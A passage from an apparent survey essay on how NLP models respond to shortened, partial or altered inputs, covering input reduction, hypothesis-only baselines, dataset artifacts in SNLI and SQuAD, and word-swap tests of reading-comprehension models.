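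The assumption that q is the same for all labels is probably wrong, because a single word is sometimes enough to indicate a contradiction. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the premise describes a man adjusting dials, and the hypothesis "a man is sleeping" shrinks to "sleeping". In another, a man in a black shirt plays a guitar, and "the man is wearing a blue shirt" shrinks to "blue". Both sentences in an SNLI pair are meant to describe the same scene, so a person can reasonably call either fragment a contradiction. One clashing word can make a sentence false, whereas a sentence is entailed only if everything in it follows from the premise. The entailment fragments "dog" and "are" omit most of what would have to follow.

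Feng and colleagues report only the accuracies, not which wrong labels the workers chose, so we can't tell guessing from real knowledge. They conclude that the fragments lack the information to support any label, which is convincing for SQuAD and for many entailment examples but too strong for contradictions.

Another of their results suggests that SNLI fragments are not just noise. They took fifty fragments per label generated with BiMPM and gave them to a different entailment model, the Decomposable Attention Model, which made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. If each model's response to a fragment depended mainly on its own design and initial weights, the two should agree far less often, perhaps on a third of the fragments. Both models were trained on SNLI, so they had probably learned some of the same associations between single words and labels. The 81.3% measures only agreement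 on the predicted label, so the second model may have been much less confident than the first.

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) applied a related procedure to language models. They used delta debugging to shorten the worked example in a prompt that asked models to turn programming requests into logical expressions. This software testing method cuts a text into segments, keeps any smaller version that still produces the required behavior, and repeats with finer segments until no single piece can be removed. Across six models (8 to 72 billion parameters) and two sampling settings, they removed an average of 65.3% of the characters without changing the logical expressions in the output. The reduction in individual runs ranged from 38.4% to 87.3%.

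The models mostly needed identifiers and logical expressions, and could do without the ordinary prose. But Alfageeh and colleagues shortened only the worked example and left the requests complete, so the models still had the full content of the task. Their result shows that prompts can be redundant, which is different from a model answering when the question is missing. It also comes from a single example of 1,749 characters, which may be unusually repetitive.

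### What deletion does to word-importance heatmaps

A heatmap colors the words of an input by importance, and people read it as showing which words the model relied on. The leave-one-out method computes importance scores by removing one word at a time. In the Super Bowl question, a leave-one-out heatmap would have revealed the problem by leaving "Broncos" uncolored, so Feng and colleagues blame the model in this case and not the heatmap. The heatmap is less helpful when an essential word stops affecting the prediction only after a few other words have been removed.

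One example is the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The passage explains that Death Wish Coffee beat nine other contenders for a free commercial. Input reduction first deleted "contest". In the heatmap for the remaining words, "advertisement" was the most important word and "QuickBooks" the least important. Deleting "QuickBooks" seemed harmless, but it made "advertisement" the least important word, so input reduction deleted that next. The question eventually shrank to "What", and the model kept the same answer throughout.

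Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. First-order sensitivity is how much the model's confidence changes when the input changes slightly, and second-order sensitivity is how much the importance scores change. For two words i and j, we can write the change in the importance of i when j disappears as

f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without both)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the confidence is 0.90 for the complete question, 0.90 without "QuickBooks", 0.50 without "advertisement" and 0.90 without either. "QuickBooks" then has an importance of 0. "Advertisement" has an importance of 0.40 when "QuickBooks" is present and 0 when it is deleted. The expression above equals 0.40. A single heatmap cannot show this change because it contains only the effects of deleting each word separately.

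Unlike the additive model, a recurrent network doesn't compute its prediction as a weighted sum of words, although a heatmap can make it look that way. It shouldn't, because "not" should have a different effect before "good" than before "bad". So a shifting heatmap isn't by itself a sign of a bad model. But because input reduction recalculates the ranking after every deletion, the words left in a fragment may not be the ones that mattered most in the complete question.

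### Whether deletion gives valid explanations

Researchers have also used deletion to grade explanations. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that justify their answers by highlighting words in the input, introduced two measures. Sufficiency is the drop in confidence when one keeps only the highlighted words, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when one removes the highlighted words, so a high value is good.

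The word "did" doesn't help a person understand why the model chose its answer span about Tesla, but it would rate as an excellent explanation if sufficiency were applied to the question words alone. Its score would be 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the 0 it would get if it had preserved the model's confidence exactly.

Hase and colleagues argue that, for a single trained model, deleting words clearly causes the change in confidence that follows. They are therefore unconvinced by the common objection that deletion makes the text unnatural, so we can't tell whether the missing information or the strange input changed the prediction. They argue instead that people misunderstand the result, because they expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence, not the influence of its design and initial weights.

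To reduce that influence, Hase and colleagues trained models on shortened inputs as well as complete ones. They added a copy of every training example, with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its words hidden at random. Then they searched for small sets of words that kept the confidence high, this time letting the search remove words from SNLI premises as well as hypotheses. For ordinary BERT models, even a random search found sets that gave confidence 1.5 points higher on average than the complete input. For models trained with shortened inputs, the best sets from a random search gave confidence 15.4 points lower than the complete input. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

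This supports the earlier argument that ordinary likelihood training allows models to be confident on fragments because the training data contain no fragments. However, the extra training changed sufficiency much less on the other datasets. SNLI may be unusual because its texts are so short.

How well an explanation scores can depend on whether the words it leaves out are deleted or replaced. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other examples. They counted how often the kept words preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. For one Llama 3.2 model on an SNLI-based dataset, explanations based on attention weights beat the random sets 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. For a Qwen model, the figures were 77.3% with deletion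 and 77.5% with replacement.

Basu and Chakraborty tested 56 English combinations of model, dataset and explanation method with deletion, and in 18 of them the supposedly important words did worse than random ones. Their comparison is stricter than asking workers which fragment they prefer, because it measures the effect on the model. It doesn't establish whether deletion or replacement is the right treatment. Replacement turned a short film review into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is hardly more natural than the shortened text.

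Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, conclude that tests based on removing words are unreliable for language models. They point out that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, for example by still predicting a sentiment when no words expressing one remain. It may also refuse to answer because the text looks odd, or change its answer because a comma is missing. But the researchers accept that an unchanged prediction can count against an explanation, since it suggests that the prediction did not depend on the highlighted words.

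A prediction can also survive deletion because the model can't do the task. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) masked the words that explanations marked as important and checked whether the label changed. Before fine-tuning, the open models they tested had nearly random accuracy on the SNLI-based dataset, and some gave much the same prediction for every input, so deleting words was unlikely to change it. Fayyaz and colleagues think that low accuracy may explain some of the inconclusive results in earlier studies. Low accuracy is less of a worry for the 2018 experiments, because BiMPM classified 85.71% of the SNLI validation examples correctly.

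*Walk the Talk?* (2025) avoids fragments by having a second language model make more realistic edits to the input. But these edits replace information instead of just removing it, so the test can't measure how confident a model is when information is missing.

Because "did" is an unnatural question, the model's behavior on it is weak evidence of why the model gave its answer to the complete question. But testing whether the model's confidence falls when the question disappears requires an unnatural input, and in this test its confidence stayed high.

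### Anchors and sufficient input subsets

Two other methods also look for small parts of an input that fix the prediction, but neither of them shortens the text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for words that keep the prediction the same whatever the other words are. A set of words A is an anchor for the input x if

probability that f(z) = f(x), for random variations z that contain A, ≥ 0.95

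Here f(x) is the model's answer, not its confidence. Each variation replaces the other words with random words of the same part of speech, favoring words with similar meanings, so the text keeps its length and grammar. In a review that calls a film "not bad", those two words together are an anchor for a positive prediction.

The search works in the opposite direction to input reduction. It starts with no words, adds the one that makes the prediction most stable, and keeps adding words until the estimated probability reaches the threshold. Testing every possible variation would take far too long, so the algorithm samples them and takes more samples for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

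One of the examples comes close to the fragments found by input reduction. A visual question answering model was given a picture of a dog and answered "dog" when asked what animal the picture featured. The anchor was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" and "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" These are complete sentences, so very short input can't be the only reason that most of the question had so little effect on the answer. But an anchor is defined by the model's answer, not its confidence, and the model may have been less confident in its answer to the toenail question than to the animal question.

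Sufficient input subsets, by contrast, set an explicit minimum for the confidence. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define one as a smallest set of features S for which

f(x with everything outside S masked) ≥ τ

where f is now the model's confidence and τ is a threshold chosen in advance. For a text, the features are its words. To mask a word, they replace its embedding with the average embedding in the data, because zeros turned out to affect the predictions more.

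Carter and colleagues' algorithm masks the least important feature at each step, much like input reduction, but it continues after the confidence drops below the threshold τ, until every feature is masked. It then restores features in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ again. They do this because the confidence can fall after one deletion and recover after the next, so stopping at the first fall could miss a much smaller set of features. The algorithm then masks the set it has found and searches the remaining features for another, so it can find several separate sets in one input, each enough for the decision.

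Input reduction guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same. Adding a probability threshold would ensure that the model is also confident on the final fragment, and it would change the result in the Super Bowl example. If we required the product of the start and end probabilities to be at least 0.80, "did practice Super?" would no longer qualify, and the shortest qualifying version in the table would be "Where did practice Super?"

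Carter and colleagues' method also has a check that input reduction lacks. If the model's confidence reaches the threshold even when every feature is masked, the algorithm returns nothing, because no part of the input can be responsible for the decision. The same check would be useful for the question reduced to "did". The DrQA reader may have favored "Colorado Springs experiments" based on the passage alone, in which case the remaining word explains very little. Running the reader with the whole question masked would test this.

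The same approach works on images. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 could remain confident with 95% of an image masked, when people could no longer recognize anything relevant in the remaining pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, pixels near the border were sufficient for training a classifier as well as testing one. A network that learns to classify photographs from their borders is using a real regularity in the dataset, even if people wanted it to learn a different one.

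## What models trained on only part of the input show

A reading model's confidence on "did" is hard to interpret because its training data contained almost no one-word questions. A partial-input baseline avoids this problem. Researchers cut every training and test example down to one part of the input, keep the original labels, then train a new model from scratch and test it.

If a model trained on only part of the input does better than always choosing the most frequent label, that part contains a cue that predicts the label, and high confidence can be justified. A hypothesis-only model learns how often each label goes with similar hypotheses, regardless of their premises. It estimates much the same thing as the ideal predictor described earlier, but with the premise missing instead of some words.

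A high score doesn't show whether a model trained on complete pairs uses the same cue, or how confident that model would be without the premise.

### Hypotheses that give away the label

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of neighboring words, on SNLI hypotheses alone. The classifier labeled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, whereas always choosing the most frequent label would have given 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from several kinds of text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most frequent label.

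To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

The measure of association between a word and a label is zero if the two occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Entailed hypotheses tended to contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Neutral ones tended to contain "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because", and contradictions tended to contain "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat".

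These words fit shortcuts that workers could use to write quickly. They could use a general word to keep a sentence true, add a detail about someone's feelings or purpose to make it uncertain, or say that someone was sleeping to contradict almost any activity in a photograph. The instructions may have encouraged some of these shortcuts, since their example of a true sentence was about animals outdoors. Length was also a cue, as 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven words or fewer, while the median neutral one had nine. But none of the five words most associated with contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many cues to reach 67.0%.

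A single word can justify high confidence in a label. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) found that 84% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" in a sample of 133,629 SNLI pairs were contradictions, as were 93% of those containing "Nobody". So if input reduction leaves only "sleeping", a confidence of about 0.84 in "contradiction" is reasonable even without the premise, although a premise about someone asleep should change it.

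In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always predicting the most frequent label.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 69.00% | 34.28% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Crowd workers | 55.52% | 35.45% |
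| SPR | Templates about the participants in an event | 86.57% | 65.44% |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 66.56% | 60.04% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 62.61% | 57.26% |
| FN+ | Premises with one word replaced | 61.11% | 57.48% |
| Add-one | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.27% | 85.27% |
| SICK | Rules for rewriting sentences | 56.87% | 56.87% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.40% | 42.40% |
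| DPR | Premises with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 49.95% | 49.95% |

The hypothesis-only model's gains over always choosing the most frequent label were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. On SPR, it even beat the best published result (80.6%) for models that read both sentences. One SPR hypothesis is that a judge was aware of a dismissal, which a person could reasonably guess is true without reading anything else. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge of the world may be a legitimate part of understanding language, unlike a habit of the workers who wrote the data, but a hypothesis-only score doesn't separate the two.

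### Reading comprehension without the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran similar tests on reading comprehension. They replaced parts of the input instead of deleting them. For a passage-only model, they gave each passage a random question but kept the correct answer. For a question-only model, they scattered the candidate answers among random words, so there was still a passage to choose from, but it contained no information.

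The SQuAD figures in the table measure word overlap (F1) and come from QANet, one of the best SQuAD models at the time. The other figures are accuracies of the Gated Attention Reader model.

| Dataset | Complete input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's books, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
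| Children's books, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |

In all the datasets except SQuAD, the question is a sentence with a word or name missing, and models can sometimes fill the gap from that sentence alone. On the children's books dataset, a memory network chose missing verbs correctly 55.7% of the time without the story and 52.5% with it. For prepositions, the figures were 56.9% and 55.2%. This isn't very surprising, because people can often supply a missing preposition from the sentence around it. On bAbI, a dataset of short artificial stories, models given only the passage, without the question, scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks.

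SQuAD looks much better. Given only the passage, QANet chose exactly the right span for 10.9% of the questions. A stronger passage-only model might do better, and some passages have only one obvious answer. But the question "did" adds very little to the passage, so the model's confidence of 0.91 would be justified only if the answer were far easier to predict from the Tesla passage than from most others.

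The question-only result is less settled. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) report 98.5% for a question-only model on SQuAD 2.0, a later version that includes questions the passage can't answer. They suggest that pretraining taught the model enough facts and grammar to find the right span in a random passage. Kaushik and Lipton used a different model and dataset, but the gap between their 4.0 and this 98.5 is so large that the two tests probably measured different things.

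### Why a low score proves little

A low score can result from a weak model rather than a lack of clues in the hypothesis. In DPR, the hypothesis repeats the whole premise with a pronoun filled in, for example "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". A person can tell that this is wrong without the premise, but the hypothesis-only model did no better than chance. SNLI scores also vary with the model. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports the accuracy of a small pretrained hypothesis-only model as 57.7% in some places and 45.80% in others. Both are below the 67.0% that fastText reached in 2018 by counting words.

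A perfect model can fail too, if the cue lies in the combination of the two parts. In their 2019 paper on partial-input baselines, Feng and colleagues built a dataset to show this. They put one of three code words in each premise (A, C or E) and another in each hypothesis (B, D or F). The pair of code words determines the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
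|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If a dataset consists of just these nine pairs, someone who sees only A or only B has a one in three chance of being right, so the premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines would both fail. Yet the dataset is trivially easy, because a model given both A and B can look up the answer without understanding any language.

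Feng and colleagues then looked for a cue of this kind in SNLI. A classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 88.28% when it read both sentences, 70.10% when it read only the hypothesis, and 74.6% when it read the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise. The researchers call the 29.90% of examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong "hard". Adding the noun raised accuracy by 4.5 points, which is about 15% of the 29.90%, so they report that one extra word solves 15% of the hard examples.

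The 15% figure assumes that the whole gain came from solving hard examples. If the model with the noun also got some easy examples wrong, it must have solved more than 15% of the hard ones, but some of those would be luck, because any newly trained model gets a slightly different set of examples right. The net gain of 4.5 points is more reliable, and is about a quarter of what the complete premise adds.

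Feng and colleagues call the noun an artefact because it seems useless to people. In one example, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera, the hypothesis is that he is crying, and the noun is "camera". Given the noun, the model correctly answered "contradiction". But people tend to smile at cameras, so the noun is some evidence about the scene, and part of the gain may come from sensible guesses like this.

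Words shared between the premise and hypothesis are a simpler cue, which a hypothesis-only model can't use. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed SNLI hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Attempts to keep workers' writing habits out of the data can make this cue stronger. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) paired existing sentences automatically and asked workers only to label them. In their Wikipedia data, the sentences of an entailed pair had 52.7% of their distinct words in common, compared with about 30% for the other labels. When workers wrote the hypotheses, the figures were 31.2% and about 23%.

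Partial-input accuracy also needs to be compared with accuracy on the complete input. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), workers wrote hypotheses over three rounds to fool a current model. Hypothesis-only models trained on this data scored 42.6% in the second round and 41.5% in the third, compared with 70% on SNLI. Models that read both sentences scored only 43.3% and 43.0%, so they had gained almost nothing from the premises despite the low hypothesis-only scores.

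### Do models trained on both sentences ignore the premise?

Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three models that read both the premise and the hypothesis. The Decomposable Attention Model, the second entailment model in the fragment experiments, scored 92.4% on the easy examples and 69.4% on the hard ones. The best of the three scored 93.4% and 72.7%.

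They concluded that the models rely heavily on artefacts. The drop of more than 20 points fits this, although some hard examples may simply have doubtful labels. But a model that used only the classifier's cues would have got almost none of the hard examples right, because the cues point to the wrong label on those examples. A score of 69.4% therefore means that the model got a lot of information from the premise.

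Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They mostly chose examples whose label a model could guess from the hypothesis, then rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. In one example, the original premise is that a girl walks an ox through a lush green field, and the hypothesis is that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the edited premise, she is on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the correct label changes from contradiction to entailment.

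A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer before and after the edit, so it could not be right both times. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached the following accuracies on the edited examples, with 50 examples in each cell:

| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

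RoBERTa's average accuracy is 73%, which is strong evidence that it had not learned to ignore the premise. Its accuracy is only 42% on neutral examples that became entailments, which is well below the rest even allowing for the small sample, and contradicts Srikanth and Rudinger's description of its accuracy as consistently above 70%. Neutral hypotheses often mention a purpose or a feeling, so the model may have learned to call such details neutral even when the premise now states them.

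RoBERTa's confidence was also measured on a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The model usually became less confident in the original answer after an edit made that answer wrong. In a small cluster of examples, however, it was highly confident before the edit and stayed so afterwards.

Elazar and colleagues replaced the whole premise with one from another, randomly chosen example. If they had deleted the premise, the unfamiliar input might have explained why a prediction changed or stayed the same, much as Hase and colleagues argue about deleted words. A random premise is still an ordinary sentence, and it is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the right label is "neutral". For each example that a model had labeled entailment or contradiction, they tried five random premises and measured how often the model changed its answer.

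The results depended mostly on the dataset. For twelve models trained on MultiNLI, the share of changed answers ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%. On RTE, a smaller entailment dataset, it was at least 97.0%. On SQuAD 2.0, where the passage was swapped and the right response was to give no answer, it was at least 97.6%. We therefore can't infer from a high hypothesis-only score whether a particular model neglects the premise, although models usually did well on datasets where that score was low.

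Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because random pairs were neutral in only 35 of the 50 cases they checked. Its photo captions often mention a man, a woman or a dog, so a random premise and hypothesis can easily seem to describe the same subject and contradict each other. The test can also be too generous to a model that predicts entailment whenever the two sentences share many words. Random sentences share few words, so such a model would change its answer after almost every swap.

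Adding examples to the prompt made one language model less sensitive to the premise. Without examples, a version of GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its MultiNLI answers when the premise was swapped. With one example per label, it changed only 66.0%, although its accuracy on ordinary pairs improved. Elazar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had memorized part of the benchmark, but that alone wouldn't explain why it changed so many more answers without examples.

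Editing a premise and swapping it for a random one test different abilities, although the results seem to conflict. Srikanth and Rudinger's edits add evidence for a new label, such as a mention of the Sahara when the hypothesis is about a ride in the desert. A random premise gives no evidence for any label, so the model has to notice that the evidence for its old answer is gone, as it must with incomplete input. A model can therefore use a relevant premise well and still answer "contradiction" when the premise is irrelevant.

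Missing training data may again be part of the reason. When Elazar and colleagues added pairs with random premises to the training set and labeled them neutral, the share of changed answers for one MultiNLI model rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs.

### Entailment data written by language models

Researchers now often have language models write training data instead of paying crowd workers. To see whether this removes the artefacts, Proebsting and Poliak gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. They then trained a BERT classifier on the hypotheses from each source.

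| Author of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The models repeated phrases far more than the workers did. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the GPT-4 labels they checked and 92.7% of the SNLI ones, so the labels were not the problem. Each hypothesis was fine on its own, and the repetition was visible only across the whole dataset.

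The models' hypotheses also shared some patterns with the workers'. A classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on SNLI itself. Proebsting and Poliak didn't filter the output or ask for variety, and all three models date from 2023, so newer models with better prompts might do better.

### Choosing an answer from the options alone

For multiple-choice questions, a partial-input baseline can use only the answer options. In the Story Cloze task, a model reads a four-sentence story and chooses the better of two endings. Poliak and colleagues describe a 2017 result in which a linear classifier matched or beat every earlier system using only the writing style of the two endings. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) lists two more datasets, COPA and ARCT, in which certain words are more common in the correct options.

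Such options are hard to filter out. SWAG, another multiple-choice dataset, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers, but BERT then solved it easily. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering may make a dataset hard only for the classifiers used as filters. BERT might instead have been better at the task itself, and its score alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

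A similar problem has appeared in benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. When an agent fails, developers can ask a language model, called a judge, which step went wrong. The judge should have to compare the steps, like the options of a multiple-choice question. In one run, an agent reports that a book is ready to be placed, and only an earlier step shows that it never found the book.

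*Auditing Failure Attribution* tested a simple word-based classifier on a benchmark for locating errors in agent runs. The classifier scored each step without seeing the others. It found the error in all 311 runs of a text-game agent, each 30 steps long with one deliberately inserted error. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found the error in 58.8% of them. The researchers note that some steps may state the mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to spot it, so the classifier's success may not come entirely from traces of how the errors were inserted.

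A second cue was clearly accidental. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error. To test whether the judges used this cue, the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. Four judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels had scored at least 99.7% before the change. The two with 1.5 billion parameters lost 97.7 and 99.0 points, and the two with 8 billion lost 35.7 and 30.9. The word-based classifier, which can't detect where the reasoning stops, lost 9.0 points, so the added text probably explains only a small part of the fine-tuned judges' losses.

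The fine-tuned judges rarely moved their answer to the new end of the reasoning, so checking only for that shift would have missed their dependence on the cue. Like most of the experiments with partial input, the audit measured the judges' accuracy but not their confidence.

On another agent benchmark, a classifier that read one step at a time and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 of those were errors that both found. The classifier was better on errors that researchers had inserted (65.7% against 48.1%) and much worse on errors that agents had made on their own (20.0% against 54.5%). Two thirds of the errors in the test set were inserted. With a smaller share of inserted errors, GPT-4.1 would have found more errors than the classifier.

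## Fluent questions that the passage cannot answer

Input reduction produces text that no one would write, such as "Where did practice Super?", and nobody has defined the right response to it. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* and avoid the problem by replacing words instead of deleting them. For example, if a passage describes how the Spanish renamed a fort, "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?" is a grammatical question that the passage doesn't answer, so high confidence in any answer from the passage is clearly a mistake.

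Undersensitivity means keeping a prediction when the input has changed in a way that should change it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, described a similar weakness as "overstability". They added a sentence to SQuAD passages that resembled the question but didn't answer it. For a question about a quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII, the added sentence gave Jeff Dean's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. But these questions still had correct answers in their passages. Testing what a model does when the answer is missing requires a model that can mark a question as unanswerable.

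### SQuAD 2.0

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, blame such errors partly on SQuAD. If every question has an answer in its passage, a model can choose the span that seems most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it. They therefore added 53,775 unanswerable questions, which crowd workers wrote about the same paragraphs, to create SQuAD 2.0. The training set contains 43,498 of them, a third of its examples.

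Each new question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales but doesn't name it. A worker asked for the treaty's name, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which the paragraph also mentions. Without these requirements, a model could identify many unanswerable questions just by detecting that the paragraph was about something else or contained no name, date or place of the right kind.

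Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 of the new questions by how they differ from the text:

| Type | Share |
|---|---|
| The paragraph implies no answer, for other reasons than those below | 24% |
| A different name, number or date | 21% |
| An antonym | 20% |
| A phrase that excludes what the paragraph says | 15% |
| A negation added or removed | 9% |
| A condition that nothing in the paragraph meets | 4% |
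| Answerable after all | 7% |

The models they tested compute a probability that the question has no answer, alongside the probabilities for possible answers, and abstain when the no-answer probability exceeds a threshold chosen on the development set. The best model scored 66.3 F1, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a system that always abstains. In a pilot experiment by Welbl and colleagues, BERT Large scored much higher, at 81.4 on the development set. It had the "no answer" option that the DrQA reader lacked, and it was trained on thousands of examples that required that option.

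### Searching for harmless-looking swaps

Welbl and colleagues looked for altered questions to which BERT Large gave the same answer as before, with a higher probability. If x is the original passage and question, x′ the same passage with the altered question, and y the model's answer to x, a swap succeeds when

P(y | x′) > P(y | x)

They used two kinds of swap. One replaces a named entity, such as a person, place or organisation, with another of the same type. The collections of replacement entities average 5,126 per type. The other replaces a word with one of the same part of speech, for example changing "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" to "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" Automatic taggers identified the types, and the replacements came from the Wikipedia paragraphs in the SQuAD 2.0 training set.

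At each step, the search tries a limited number of random replacements and runs the model on every altered question. If none succeeds, it continues with a beam search like the one in input reduction, making further replacements in the five versions with the highest probability for the original answer. It stops at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds. With 256 candidates per step and six rounds, it needs at most 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 model runs per question.

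In the Fort Caroline example, the passage says that the Spanish attacked the fort and renamed it San Mateo. The model correctly answered "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" with a confidence of 0.98. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, the model's confidence in "San Mateo" rose to 0.99. The correct response to the altered question is "no answer", which received a confidence of at most 0.01.

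Deleting the name would have been a much weaker test here. "What was renamed to after the Spanish attack?" is poor English, but a reader could still guess "San Mateo" because the quoted text mentions only one renaming. The original question contained more information than the model needed to find the answer, and the altered question shows that the model did not use the extra information to check whether the answer fits.

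### How often the search succeeds

Welbl and colleagues ran the search on SQuAD 2.0 questions from articles that the model had not seen in training, and excluded questions that the model had already marked "no answer". With one round and 32 candidates, part-of-speech swaps succeeded for more than 60% of the questions. A larger search raised this to 95%. Named-entity swaps succeeded for 34% with the smallest search. The table gives their success rates with more rounds, and the rates for NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, some of them unanswerable.

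| Candidates per step | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large, SQuAD 2.0 | 44.0% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 54.7% |
| BERT Base, NewsQA | 34.2% | 34.7% | 36.4% | 37.3% |

These rates are the share of questions for which at least one swap succeeded, not the share of swaps that succeeded. If each of 32 random swaps has a 1.3% chance of success, at least one will succeed for about 34% of questions. So the rates don't measure how often a random change of name would leave the model's answer in place. When Welbl and colleagues replaced the whole question with an unrelated one from the dataset, the swap rarely succeeded, although the model still answered "Catholic orthodoxy" when a question about proof systems replaced one about the Normans' religion.

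The table also suggests that some questions are far more vulnerable than others. If all SQuAD 2.0 questions were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the chance of failing eight times would be 0.56 to the eighth power, or about 1%, so eight times as many candidates would raise the success rate from 44.0% to about 99%. The actual rate rose only to 54.7%.

RoBERTa was less vulnerable, at 34.5% with the largest search. But BERT was also vulnerable on 90.7% of the questions on which the search fooled RoBERTa. This suggests the weakness comes partly from the questions or the training data, not just from one model's random initial weights.

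A swap can meet the success criterion even when the model's confidence is low. One counted because confidence rose from 0.38 to 0.40. On average, confidence on the vulnerable questions rose from 0.729 to 0.782 after the swap, while questions for which the search found no successful swap started at 0.838. Part of this difference in starting confidence may come from the criterion, because a low starting probability is easier to exceed. The criterion also misses cases like a fall from 0.98 to 0.97 on an unanswerable question, which would be nearly as bad as the Fort Caroline example.

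### How many of the altered questions are valid

A swap can also produce nonsense or a question with the same answer as the original, so Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful swaps of each kind from the largest search.

| Altered question | Part of speech | Named entity |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: unanswerable, or needs a different answer | 51% | 84% |
| Syntax error | 10% | 6% |
| Makes no sense | 24% | 5% |
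| Same correct answer as before | 15% | 5% |

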